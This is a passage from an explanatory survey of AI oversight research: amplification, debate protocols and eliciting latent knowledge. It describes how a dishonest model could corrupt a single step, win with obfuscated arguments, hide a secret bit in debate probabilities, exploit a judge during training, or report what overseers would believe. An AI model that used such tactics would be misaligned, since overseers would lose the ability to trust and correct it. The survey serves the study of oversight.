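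Yudkowsky's other main doubt was whether people can understand enough in a short time. As he understood the plan, each simulated person would work for at most a day, because nobody could collect enough examples of month-long work. He asked how people who start with arithmetic and can learn algebra in a day could together invent Hessian-free optimization, a method of training neural networks that requires calculus. He thought they could do this only by executing a program that none of them understood, which is the Chinese room again. He also argued that much of human intelligence is not verbal, and that someone who can reason aloud about the game of Go but cannot learn from playing it lacks an important ability.

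Christiano conceded that amplification cannot do better than a human who thinks for an arbitrarily long time. But he expected that even people who each have little time would eventually reach good enough answers to the questions that matter. He thought the disagreement was about whether cognitive work can be split up, and he proposed to settle it with experiments on simple tasks.

### Experiments with divided work

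*Factored cognition* is the idea that people or models can solve a hard problem by dividing it into small pieces, each of which a worker can handle without seeing the whole. The research organization Ought tested this with human participants. By October 2019, more than 60 of them were working a combined total of over 150 hours a week. Ought had first studied how people split up tasks, then switched to splitting up the evaluation of an expert's work, which is closer to what an overseer does. It also tried having language models do the splitting, and reached 30% accuracy on a set of complex questions.

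In a later experiment, Ought prepared short arguments for claims about film reviews. Each participant judged one step of an argument without seeing the review or the other steps. Participants caught some invalid arguments because a step looked implausible, but they often disagreed about which steps were valid. Ought concluded that the method was brittle in its current form, even for arguments of one to five steps.

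Some problems divide more easily. *Solving Math Problems by Relay* describes an experiment in which people took short turns at a shared problem. One problem about prime numbers needed a fast way to test whether a number is prime, and a participant could write that test in ten minutes without understanding the rest. But this is a favourable case, because a prime test is a standard piece of code with a clear purpose.

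EleutherAI, a research group, tried something similar with GPT-3, a 2020 language model. The model had to work out nested arithmetic expressions, either all at once or one step at a time.

| Levels of nesting | Correct, one step at a time | Correct, all at once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 15% |
| 2 | 39% | 4% |
| 3 | 17% | 2% |

Working in steps made a correct answer about four times as likely at one level of nesting and about eleven times as likely at three. This is encouraging for iterated amplification, which only requires the team to do better than a single copy. But accuracy fell from 66% to 17%, because one wrong step is enough to spoil the result. Christiano and colleagues saw a much smaller drop in their toy tasks, where the team was slightly less accurate at each level than the model had been one level below.

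Newer models make far fewer arithmetic mistakes than GPT-3, so they can complete more steps before accuracy drops this far. However, GPT-3's mistakes were accidental. A model with a reason to mislead its overseer would only have to corrupt one step, and could choose the one hardest to check.

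## Debate: two systems argue before a weaker judge

Debate gives a second model a reason to find the corrupted step. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed training two models to argue against each other in front of a human judge. Both models answer the same question, then take turns making short statements. The judge decides which model said the most useful true things, and the game is zero-sum. After training, the developers can use the answers without running the debate.

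Neither model has to defend a falsehood, because both may give the same answer. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If this is true, a model that lies will lose to one that exposes the lie, so training should push both towards telling the truth as convincingly as they can. Irving and his co-authors thought only experiments could show whether the claim holds in a given setting.

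### Why the judge needs to see only one path

One of their examples is the question of where to go on holiday. One debater, Alice, answers Alaska, and the other, Bob, answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks, and if Alice has no answer, he wins.

A complete comparison would be a large tree of arguments about beaches, seasons and prices, with objections to each and replies to those. The debate follows one path through it. If both debaters choose their best argument at every turn, the path is good evidence about the whole tree, because Alice would have used a better objection to Bali if she had one. The rules also stop her from changing the subject. If she responds to Bali by proposing Hawaii, she concedes that Bali beats Alaska and should lose.

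It is easier to see how debate reduces the judge's work when the question has an exact answer. Irving and colleagues describe a debate about the number of primes in a range. In a small version, Alice claims there are seven primes up to 16, when there are six. She has to say how many lie in each half of the range, and her two figures must add up to seven. At least one of them is therefore false, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way.

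| Range in dispute | Alice's figures for the two halves | True figures | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 4 and 3 | 4 and 2 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 1 | 13–16 |
| 13–16 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 | 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 1 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 15 |

After four rounds, the only question left is whether 15 is prime, and the judge can see that it is 3 × 5. The judge has done a few additions and checked one number out of 16. Doubling the range adds one round, so a debate about the primes below 2¹⁰⁰ would take about 100 rounds, whereas testing every number would take about 10³⁰ checks.

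Irving and colleagues put this in terms of complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time or memory they require. They replace the human judge with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. On its own, H can answer only questions in the class P. If a single model proposes an answer and H checks it, they can settle questions in NP, where solutions may be hard to find but are easy to check. With two debaters, Alice wins if she has an opening statement x₀ such that, whatever reply x₁ Bob gives, she has a further statement x₂, and so on until H rules for her:

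∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1

If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question q, formulas of this kind cover all of PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Perfect play in a version of Go with a limit on turns is one example. A polynomial-time judge can therefore decide any PSPACE question if both debaters play optimally. But the theorem puts no limit on the debaters' computing power, and Irving and colleagues present it only as an analogy for debates between real models.

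### Flaws that neither debater can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on tests of debate with human debaters and judges, mostly on physics questions. They found several ways for a dishonest debater to win and changed the rules to prevent them. For example, a debater could make an ambiguous statement and later choose whichever meaning was convenient. Their *cross-examination* rule lets the opponent question a copy of the debater saved when it made the statement. The copy hasn't seen the rest of the debate, so it can't adjust its answers to fit what was said later.

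They found no fix for the *obfuscated argument*, which both debaters know to be flawed although neither can locate the flaw. In their simplest example, the debaters argue over whether RSA-2048, the product of two very large primes, has any prime factors. Computers can show that such a number is not prime without finding its factors, so both debaters know the answer. The dishonest one argues that there is no prime factor below some number X and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't tell which without knowing where a factor lies. If it picks a half at random, the dishonest debater can split that half again. In the debate about primes up to 16, Bob could always name the false half because he could count the primes himself.

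Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this particular trick to work, because an honest debater might convince the judge that factoring is much harder than testing for primality. But they built less obvious versions for every physics question they were studying. The dishonest debater repeatedly picks subclaims that sound relevant and would support the wrong answer, each of which has about a 50% chance of being true even if that answer is wrong. Ten independent subclaims like this have only about a one in a thousand chance of all being true, so the argument almost certainly contains a false one, but neither debater knows which.

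The judge cannot distrust every long argument, because honest arguments can be long too. Two honest arguments about physics each had about 30 steps with less than half of the argument tree written out. To rule for the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure about a single step, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unrealistic.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can be trusted only when an argument is small enough to search for a flaw, or robust enough to survive a few flaws, and they thought many important decisions have no argument of either kind. Experts are often justified in being 90% confident of something without being able to write out an argument that a layperson could check step by step. For debaters with unlimited computation, cross-examination had extended the class of problems debate can decide from PSPACE to the larger class NEXP. With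 polynomial-time debaters, they would trust only conclusions in MA, which are roughly those with a short proof that an efficient judge could check using random choices.

### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes a debate that an honest debater can win in polynomial time, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the task is.

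In the simplest version with cross-examination, Alice writes out every step of her reasoning. Bob points to one step that he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. An honest Bob can find any error by working through the steps himself, and he has none to point to if Alice's reasoning is correct. For a long legal contract, for example, human raters would read only a small, fixed number of sentences.

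People don't always agree, so another version lets Alice state probabilities. Suppose she reviews the evidence on whether caffeine helps students learn and leaves out one study because of a methodological flaw. She estimates a 75% chance that a human rater would agree about the flaw. If Bob disputes her estimate, the question goes to human raters, and Alice wins if the share who agree with her is close enough to 75%.

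The number of judgements needed depends on how sensitive the conclusion is to small errors. Suppose that shifting the probabilities of all the human judgements by at most one percentage point shifts the conclusion's probability by at most K points. The number of judgements needed then grows with K². Even for K = 1, the published formula gives about 20 million judgements to settle one disputed step, because the protocol has to detect a deviation of 1 in 600. A constant number of judgements can therefore still be large, although better constants may well be possible.

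The design prevents obfuscation by making Alice write everything down in steps that a person could check. But as *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out, an argument in this form can be far too long to write out, even when the model's own reasoning is short. The debaters could then explore only part of the argument, which makes obfuscated arguments possible again.

### Estimating where the flaw might be

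In *prover-estimator debate*, Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator. Bob no longer has to find the flaw and only has to estimate how likely it is to be in each place. A 2025 preprint introduced the idea, but its main theorem contained an error in how it defined a condition called stability. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives a corrected version.

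1. Alice says whether a claim is true, and Bob gives the probability p that it is. Alice gets a small initial reward, which is larger on average the more Bob's probability favours her answer.
2. Alice says whether p is too low, too high or about right. She then splits the claim into subclaims whose answers would settle it.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
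4. The protocol draws one combination at random, using Bob's probabilities, and works out whether it would make the original claim true (z = 1) or false (z = 0). Alice receives s·(z − p), where s is 1 if she said that p was too low, −1 if she said too high and 0 otherwise. Bob receives the opposite amount.
5. Alice picks a subclaim, and the debate continues from step 2 with Bob's probability for that subclaim as the new p. The stakes grow by a fixed factor ρ in every round.
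6. In the last round, a human judgement takes the place of z.

Suppose Alice defends a false claim with ten subclaims. Both debaters know that exactly one subclaim is false, but neither knows which. Under the older rules, Bob would have to pick one and would be right only one time in ten. Now he can say that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. It follows that the original claim is false, as he said at the start, and that each subclaim has a 90% chance of being true.

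If Alice picks a subclaim and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 when the subclaim is true and loses 0.9 when it is false. Her average gain is zero, because 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.1 × 0.9. It can be positive only if she knows more about where the flaw is than Bob's probabilities reflect.

#### Stability

A dishonest Bob could use the same answer against an honest Alice. If all ten subclaims are true, he can still say that one of them is false. He is then wrong by only 0.1 on each subclaim but completely wrong about the conclusion. To rule this out, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require an honest argument to be *ρ-stable*, meaning that if each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε.

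An argument that needs all ten subclaims has ρ = 10, and a longer chain would have a larger ρ. An argument that adds together many pieces of evidence is more stable. If two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, a quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are.

Because the stakes grow, an honest Alice eventually wins back more than she has lost. But a larger ρ also makes training slower. With ten subclaims at each of four levels, an opponent who checks subclaims at random would find a single flaw in about one debate in 10,000. With ρ = 4, training would need about 4⁴ = 256 debates to get a useful signal, ignoring constant factors. For chains of ten subclaims, where ρ is also 10, this advantage over random checking disappears.

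The protocol needs stable arguments to be useful, but not to be safe. If Alice has only an unstable argument, an honest Bob can still keep her reward low, so the protocol may reject a true claim but does not reward false ones. This would mainly affect arguments such as mathematical proofs, where a single wrong step can invalidate the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking those by computer and using debate for less exact claims.

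The theorem shows that a suitable Bob of limited size exists, but not how to find him. The proof builds him with a procedure that needs the true answers, which nobody would have in practice. The limit on his size is also generous, growing at least eightfold for every subclaim Alice adds per round. The guarantee is about average rewards over many questions, so the judge can still be wrong in a particular debate, and good averages fall short of the goal in the 2016 paper.

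### A correct verdict with a hidden message

The designs so far try to get a correct verdict. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that a debater can help produce one and still use the debate for another purpose. In its example, Alice has to argue that a bridge is unsafe, but she also wants to suggest that neglected maintenance caused the damage. She can choose evidence that does both and still win, because the bridge is in fact unsafe.

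They prove a version of this for the doubly efficient protocol in which Alice states probabilities. She wants to convey one secret bit, so she shifts every probability slightly up if the bit is 1 and slightly down if it is −1. Bob's own estimates contain random error, so he disputes only differences too large to be noise. If Alice's shift is small enough, her chance of winning changes by less than two percentage points, but the information in the transcript grows at least in proportion to the number of rounds times the square of the shift.

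For K = 1, the theorem covers shifts of up to 1 in 2,400, so conveying the bit could take millions of rounds. Each round is a single step of a computation, so a very long task might have that many. The result is a proof of concept and involves no experiments with language models.

As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues also propose letting Bob challenge the average error over a window of recent rounds. Random errors tend to cancel out over many rounds, but a steady shift does not. The window would need at least 256 rounds to detect the largest shifts that their first theorem allows. An honest Alice would still win at least 60% of the time when her claim is true, but one who shifted her answers by a detectable amount would win less than 1% of the time. A longer window catches smaller shifts but makes more work for the judge.

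This resembles the problem of messages hidden in cat pictures. In both cases the visible output can be good by the overseer's standards, so an opponent who looks only for false claims has nothing to report.

### Tests with judges who know less

To test debate, researchers need debaters who know more than the judge and a way to check who was right. In 2018, Irving and colleagues gave the debaters a picture of a handwritten digit that the judge could not see. The judge was an image classifier that had learned to recognize digits from four or six random pixels. One debater argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing pixels to the judge. With six pixels, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

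The honest debater benefited from a rule that the dishonest debater had to name its digit in advance. When the dishonest debater could change its answer during the game, the honest debater won only 74.4% of the time. Both debaters searched ahead with full access to the judge, so the experiment tested nearly optimal play.

Debate tests that use language often let only the debaters read a text, such as a long story. Others use a weaker model as the judge. In *sandwiching*, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021 and Samuel Bowman and colleagues formalized in 2022, non-experts use a model to try to match the performance of experts, who then check the non-experts' results. The method gets its name because the model's abilities lie between those of the two groups. Researchers can use sandwiching to test debate, amplification and other forms of oversight.

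Early results were mixed, according to the reviews in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) and *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026). In 2022, short debates about hidden stories did not significantly help judges. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues found that debates between skilled humans helped, while debates between copies of GPT-4 did not. Akbir Khan and colleagues got better results in 2024 from models debating a hidden text, and judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive. The same year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues found that when there was no hidden text, debate had no consistent advantage over letting the judge answer alone.

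Carro and colleagues tested debate on little-known scientific and technical subjects, such as mirror life and supersonic aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended an assigned answer in three turns of at most 100 words. The judges chose between the two answers before and after the debate. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a mistaken general belief about the subject.

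| Study | Judge | Compared with | Accuracy without debate | Accuracy with debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irving and colleagues | Image classifier, 6 pixels | Random pixels | 59.4% | 88.9% |
| Irving and colleagues | Image classifier, 4 pixels | Random pixels | 48.2% | 85.2% |
| Carro and colleagues | People judging alone | Their earlier answers | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | Groups of people, weighted vote | Their earlier answers | 45.8% | 65.3% |
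| Carro and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | Its earlier answers | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4 | Its earlier answers | 85.3% | 79.0% |

People clearly benefited from the debates, but 57.6% accuracy is still a weak signal for training, since a coin toss would be right half the time. They did not benefit from *consultancy*, where a single model argues for an assigned answer and the judge can ask it questions; accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Carro and colleagues also say that the benefit of debate carried over to related questions, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but their own statistical test does not support this (p = 1.0). The drop for Claude Sonnet 4 may also be due to chance (p = 0.068).

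These experiments don't show what happens as the gap between debater and judge widens. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) summarizes a study by Joshua Engels and colleagues, who compared four oversight games, including debate, a game about code with hidden back doors, and the party game Mafia. Debate worked best for a given difference in skill between the overseer and the system being overseen, but every game worked less well as that system became stronger.

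### Training the debaters

Most of these tests used models that had not been trained to win debates, although the 2018 proposal was about the effects of such training. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this training on mathematics problems. One model plays both Alice, who writes a solution, and Bob, who argues that it is wrong. A smaller model that does not learn during training reads both and votes eight times. Alice's reward is the share of votes that accept her solution, and Bob's is the rest. The baseline is the same training without Bob.

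Without a critic, Alice learned to exploit the judge. Her reward kept rising while her solutions got worse, and the judge's verdicts depended less and less on whether she was right. With Bob as the critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Alice's best accuracy was 74.7% with Bob and 72.6% without him, compared with 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. The judge could solve 66.7% of the problems by itself.

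The difference of two percentage points matters less than the fact that accuracy did not fall afterwards. When nobody knows the right answers, developers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so they can't stop training at that point. An even weaker judge was easier to exploit, but an extra round for Alice to reply to the criticism made up for this.

The result depended on limiting Bob's criticism to 150 words. Without a limit, Bob wrote more and more and soon won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long answers. Kenton and colleagues think debate training probably leads to exploiting the judge unless the rules restrict the players. They acknowledge that a short limit can keep a critic from explaining a real flaw clearly. A similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in 2026 also improved Alice's accuracy, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

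### What debate leaves to be assumed

A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In 2025, Marie Buhl and colleagues sketched one for the UK AI Security Institute that relies on debate. It combines theoretical results with experiments, and needs further assumptions about training and deployment to conclude that a system that succeeds in debates is honest. Brown-Cohen and colleagues, one of whom also worked on the sketch, write that it still has many gaps.

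Debate addresses the part of informed oversight where a system withholds information its overseer needs. If Alice plagiarizes a novel, Bob has a reason to name the book she copied, and the judge can then compare the two. Bob only has to know the relevant fact and be able to prove it, so the judge doesn't need ascription universality, the property of knowing everything the agent knows.

But Bob may not know it either. In Christiano's toy model, where Alice cheats with a secret string, an opponent who cannot see or reproduce her computation faces the same hopeless search as the overseer. Being a copy of Alice doesn't help if she chose the string at random. A 2026 study by Elasky and colleagues suggests a similar limit applies to real models, at least without debate training. In that study, debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

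Even a capable opponent has to learn to use its knowledge. The theorems describe an equilibrium in which neither player can do much better by changing strategy, but they don't show that ordinary training will reach it. Kenton and colleagues had to cut the learning rate by three quarters to keep training stable with two players. They also cite a 2026 study by Gould and colleagues, in which criticism made answers more accurate but optimizing the critic through self-play added little.

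The judge's errors also have to be limited. Irving and colleagues worried in 2018 that people might believe what fits their existing opinions, regardless of what the debaters say. The doubly efficient protocol allows for judgements that vary at random, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when the judge is consistently wrong about some questions. Voudouris and colleagues argued in 2026 that such errors could let dishonest debaters win, and that a diverse jury might reduce the danger. Carro and colleagues tried panels of three to seven models as judges, but none of their methods of combining the verdicts significantly improved accuracy.

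## Eliciting latent knowledge: training a model to say what it knows

In debate, an opponent can expose a hidden fact only if it knows the fact too. The model that proposed the action often knows it, so it would be simpler to ask that model. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK) is the problem of training a model to report what it knows, including facts its trainers cannot check. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) set out the problem in a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that Christiano had founded earlier that year.

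### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* uses the example of the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond. The owner can watch the diamond through a camera but can't operate all the machinery, so an AI system operates it. One part of the system, the *predictor*, takes the latest footage and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs the video the camera would record next. People judge some of these videos, and another model learns to predict their judgements. The system then carries out the actions whose video this second model rates highest.

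Many action sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. One might stop a thief, while another might let the thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera. Both produce the same video, so both get the same score. This is the same problem as the fake sandwich. More cameras might help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues did not want owners to be in an arms race with their own security system.

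However, the predictor correctly predicted that the camera would still show a diamond after the theft, so its computation almost certainly represented the picture in some way. Christiano and his co-authors therefore add a *reporter*, a second output of the same network that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" If the answer is no, people can reject the plan without understanding how the theft works.

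"Eliciting latent knowledge" does not formally define knowledge. Roughly, a model knows a fact if some feature of its computation tracks the fact and this improves the model's predictions. Theρ report also restricts the problem to plain questions with clear answers. If someone replaces a chair piece by piece within a minute, the reporter does not have to decide whether it is still the same chair, but it must not claim that the chair looks the same because nothing happened to it.

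### Two reporters with the same score

The obvious way to train the reporter is to ask it about scenes that people fully understand, such as clumsy break-ins, and reward correct answers, in the hope that it will then answer honestly about scenes that nobody understands.

But at least two very different reporters would do well in this training. To describe them, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the person both reason with a *Bayes net*, a set of variables with arrows showing which depend on which. The person's net might have one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's bag". The predictor's net might instead have a variable for each point in space, whose value is what is there.

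The *direct translator* goes through these points, finds the diamond and gives the matching human description. The *human simulator* uses only the actions and the predicted video to work out what a person who saw them would believe.

| Scene | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| No theft | In the vault | In the vault |
| Theft in full view of the camera | In a robber's bag | In a robber's bag |
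| Theft hidden by a picture | In a robber's bag | In the vault |

Hidden thefts cannot appear in the training data with correct labels, because people would label them wrongly. The two reporters give the same answers on everything else, so the data give no reason to prefer the honest one. Labelling errors even favour the human simulator. If people label 10,000 scenes and get 20 wrong (invented figures), the human simulator matches all 10,000 labels and the direct translator matches only 9,980.

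ARC's method is a game in which a "builder" proposes a training strategy and a "breaker" describes a conceivable situation where it produces a dishonest reporter. The breaker does not have to show that the situation is likely, so a counterexample can use a predictor that reasons with a tidy Bayes net, even though real networks do not. Failing for this simple predictor is enough to reject a strategy, and Christiano and colleagues doubted that a messier predictor would make honesty easier to train.

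### Why better-informed people are not enough

ARC first considered improving the labels. Someone operating the vault could try to fool other people and then label the scene herself. This would catch a reporter that simulates an ordinary observer, but not one that simulates a very thorough observer. If an operator could exploit any of 100 weaknesses in the camera's software, the thorough reporter would check for all 100, but it would still miss an attack based on physics that no human understands.

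AI assistants might teach people that physics. Christiano and colleagues assume here that amplification, debate and recursive reward modelling all work, and that the assistants honestly explain everything they can. Even so, a network that predicts how proteins fold may take much less compute to train than one that can also explain why a protein folds as it does. With only about as much compute as the original system needed, people might never learn everything the predictor knows. The reporter's answers could then match people's best understanding instead of the facts.

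People could also adopt whatever model of the world predicts best, even one they could never have discovered themselves. But the best model may have no variable for a diamond, and then it doesn't help them say where the diamond is. Matching a model's concepts to human ones is called *ontology identification*, and most of ARC's analysis is about this part of ELK.

This seriously limits the methods that grew out of informed oversight. By 2021 Christiano thought the most severe difficulties of amplification and debate would remain even if everything else about them worked.

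### Penalties that might favour the honest reporter

If both reporters fit the training data equally well, training could include a penalty that is larger for the human simulator, such as a penalty on complexity. The human simulator has to contain a model of how a person understands the world, while the direct translator only needs to encode how the predictor represents each human concept.

Suppose writing down the human model takes a billion numbers and writing down the translation takes 100 million (again, invented figures). The penalty then favours the translator. The human model has a fixed size, but the translation gets longer as the predictor's concepts move further from human ones, for example from solid objects to molecules, atoms and fields. Once the translation takes two billion numbers, the same penalty favours the human simulator.

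Penalizing computation time might favor the translator, because the human simulator must reason through a person's whole view of a scene to answer even one question, while the translator can reuse what the predictor has already worked out. But in a predictor with 10¹³ variables, even looking up an answer may take a long time. Designers could respond by choosing training scenes that require a lot of reasoning from the human simulator, though some hard scenes, such as one with an encrypted message, would defeat both reporters. Christiano and colleagues considered this counterexample less decisive than the one against penalizing complexity, and left open whether some set of scenes would give the translator a lasting advantage.

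Another penalty counts all the computation the predictor must finish before the reporter can answer. This discourages the reporter from relying on the final video, which is what people see, because the predictor works out events in the vault first and the video last. Suppose a thief takes the diamond at minute 5, and the picture in front of the camera tears at minute 50. The translator can answer "no" once the predictor has reached minute 5, but the human simulator has to wait until minute 50 to find out whether a person would notice.

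The counterexample is a more careful thief, who tampers with the camera at minute 1 and takes the diamond at minute 5 only if nobody will be able to tell. By minute 1 it is clear that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not whether the theft will happen. A dishonest reporter can take a shortcut by answering "yes" as soon as the diamond is sure to be safe or people are sure to think so. It then answers four minutes before the translator can. If the shortcut ever saves time during training, the penalty favors it.

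ARC also considered checking a reporter's answers against each other across many scenes. Suppose that repeatedly reading one part of the computer's memory can corrupt the camera. The predictor has learned this, so after such reading it assigns a 49% chance to tampering and a 1% chance to the vault stopping the thief. People don't know that the memory matters, so the human simulator reports about a 25% chance of each explanation for a safe-looking diamond. It reports almost no chance of both, although two unrelated events with these probabilities would coincide about 6% of the time. People could penalize this pattern without understanding how the memory affects the camera. But a dishonest reporter could learn to adjust its answers to pass the checks.

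Christiano put the chance that ELK has a worst-case solution at perhaps 50%, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25%. In early 2022 ARC offered prizes for new proposals. It received 197 proposals, none of which solved the problem, and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000. Including smaller awards for honourable mentions, it spent $274,000.

### What changed from the 2016 problems

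ELK continues two of the problems from 2016. Christiano and colleagues list generalizable environmental goals among the earlier problems closest to theirs, and describe ELK as a possible approach to that problem. If the reward depends on an honest answer about where the diamond is, the model no longer gets any reward for tampering with the camera.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" mentions informed oversight only in a footnote, but the two problems are closely related, because in both the evaluator has to learn what the system knows about its own action. In Christiano's toy model, the overseer lacked only the secret string in the other system's memory. The reporter is an attempt to extract information from such a memory without first understanding how the system stores it.

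ELK only requires people to understand the question and the answer, whereas amplification required the overseer to be stronger than the model. This makes the overseer's job easier but training harder, because nobody can check the answers that matter most.

The other difference is that the solution must work in the worst case, whatever kind of predictor the training produces. This builds in the 2016 requirement that a method keep working as systems become more capable. Christiano and colleagues also require the solution to be competitive, meaning that training the system with a reporter should take only slightly more resources than training it without one. But their test of success is weaker than the guarantees Taylor and colleagues had in mind, because it only requires that nobody can think of a counterexample.

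They also deal only partly with deceptive systems. Most of their analysis assumes a predictor that only draws inferences, but training might produce a predictor that contains a goal-directed system. They hoped to handle that case by applying ELK to the inner system as well, but were pessimistic about doing this without more research.

### An impossibility theorem

In June 2026, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turned the argument about the two reporters into a theorem. They describe the environment as a diagram of variables and the causal links between them, including the agent's answers and its reward. The agent has its own model of the same variables. If Pr_A is the probability according to that model and o is what the agent observes, an answer y to a question about the variable Y is *honest* when

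Pr_A(Y = y | o) ≥ Pr_A(Y = ŷ | o) for every alternative ŷ.

An answer is *honest* if no other answer seems more likely to the agent, and *truthful* if it is correct. An agent that gives sunshine a probability of 60%, rain 20% and fog 20% is honest if it answers "sunshine", even if it is raining. The definition of honesty covers only the agent's best guess, so the agent may leave out its 40% doubt and still count as honest.

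During training, an evaluator rewards each answer that matches the evaluator's own best guess. The theorems are about *robustly capable* agents, which always choose the policy with the highest expected reward in the situations under consideration. By Theorem 5.1, every robustly capable agent is dishonest if the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the agent can learn to predict. Theorem 5.2 covers an evaluator that makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. In that case, any training strategy indifferent between robustly capable agents may produce an *evaluation simulator*, a generalization of the human simulator.

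One of their examples is an agent that says whether computer code is correct, with an engineer as the evaluator. To add some numbers, suppose the engineer overlooks a certain timing bug 98% of the time, and the agent is sure that a program contains it. If such programs appear in training, the answer "faulty" gets an average reward of 0.02 and "correct" gets 0.98, so the agent does best by lying. This is the situation in Theorem 5.1. If the engineer instead misjudged a random 10% of all programs, "faulty" would get an average reward of 0.9, and the agent would do best by answering honestly.

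Now suppose the developers remove every program with a timing bug from the training data, and the engineer judges all the others correctly. An honest agent and an agent that predicts the engineer's verdict will both earn full reward. They differ only later, when a program with a timing bug turns up and the second agent calls it correct. Reward alone therefore gives a training strategy no basis for choosing between them, which is Theorem 5.2. In the proof, an agent that aims to agree with the evaluator everywhere also tells the truth on all the training data, so the strategy may return it.

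The paper's title overstates its result. The theorem shows that training may produce an evaluation simulator, but not how likely this is. It also covers only strategies that are indifferent between equally capable agents. ARC's penalties are all attempts to avoid that indifference, so the theorem confirms that ARC's simplest strategy fails but doesn't settle whether the penalties work.

Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent and the developers divide the world into the same variables, so they don't address ontology identification. In one way this strengthens the result, because training can fail to pick out the honest agent even when the agent's concepts don't need translating. But their framework can't define an honest answer from a model that has no concept of a diamond.

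More encouragingly, they also show that if an agent is capable enough and its observations determine the answer, its best guess will be true. Honesty and truthfulness then coincide, so rewarding true answers rewards honesty wherever the evaluator can tell what is true.

### Ways around the theorem

A training strategy can avoid the theorem if it favors the honest agent for some other reason, such as a *prior*, a built-in preference among reporters. ARC's penalties are attempts to construct one. None of them works in the worst case, but they may still be useful in combination. If people had to deploy a powerful system at short notice, Christiano and colleagues would train many reporters with different penalties and data, and treat a plan as suspect if any one of them reported tampering. A reporter that goes wrong will probably say what people would believe, so a single warning should count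 for more than reassurance from the majority. This reasoning fails if the training rewards reporters for raising alarms or for disagreeing with each other.

#### Separating facts from what people say

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose a design called Scientist AI, which Ward, a co-author of the impossibility theorem, also worked on. Scientist AI would learn from labelled statements instead of raw text. If a guard writes in an email that the diamond is safe, the training data record that the guard wrote this, which is true whether or not the diamond is safe. "The diamond is safe" becomes a hidden variable, which the model has to use when it explains why the guard wrote the email.

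For example, suppose the diamond is equally likely to be safe or stolen, and the guard writes in an email that it is safe 99% of the time when it is safe and 90% of the time when it is stolen. The model should then give a 94.5% chance that the guard will write this but, after reading the email, only a 52% chance that the diamond is safe. A system trained to imitate people would learn the first kind of prediction, while developers could ask Scientist AI for the second.

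It is hard to ensure that the hidden variable "the diamond is safe" means what the developers mean by it, even where nobody has observed the truth. Bengio and colleagues assume that a single fact usually explains statements from many sources more compactly than a separate account of each speaker would, and that the distinction between facts and claims carries over to new subjects. They acknowledge that these assumptions need empirical support. ARC's breaker could reply that "a careful observer would think the diamond is safe" explains the same emails at least as well. The variable would then mean what such an observer would believe, which is what the human simulator reports.

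Bengio and colleagues accept that their design does not fully solve ELK, because the network may have beliefs that it cannot express as statements. They argue that safety does not require a full solution, because the predictor would have to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions to cause serious harm. Their upper bound on the chance of getting such a predictor is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training loss, multiplied by the factor by which training might increase that share. If the share were one in a billion and the factor 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million.

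They argue that both quantities are small, but their figures are only illustrative. The human simulator is a reason for caution, because a single simple rule, to report what people would believe, produces coordinated errors in all the cases where people are fooled. Such errors may therefore be less of a coincidence than the argument requires.

#### Looking inside the model

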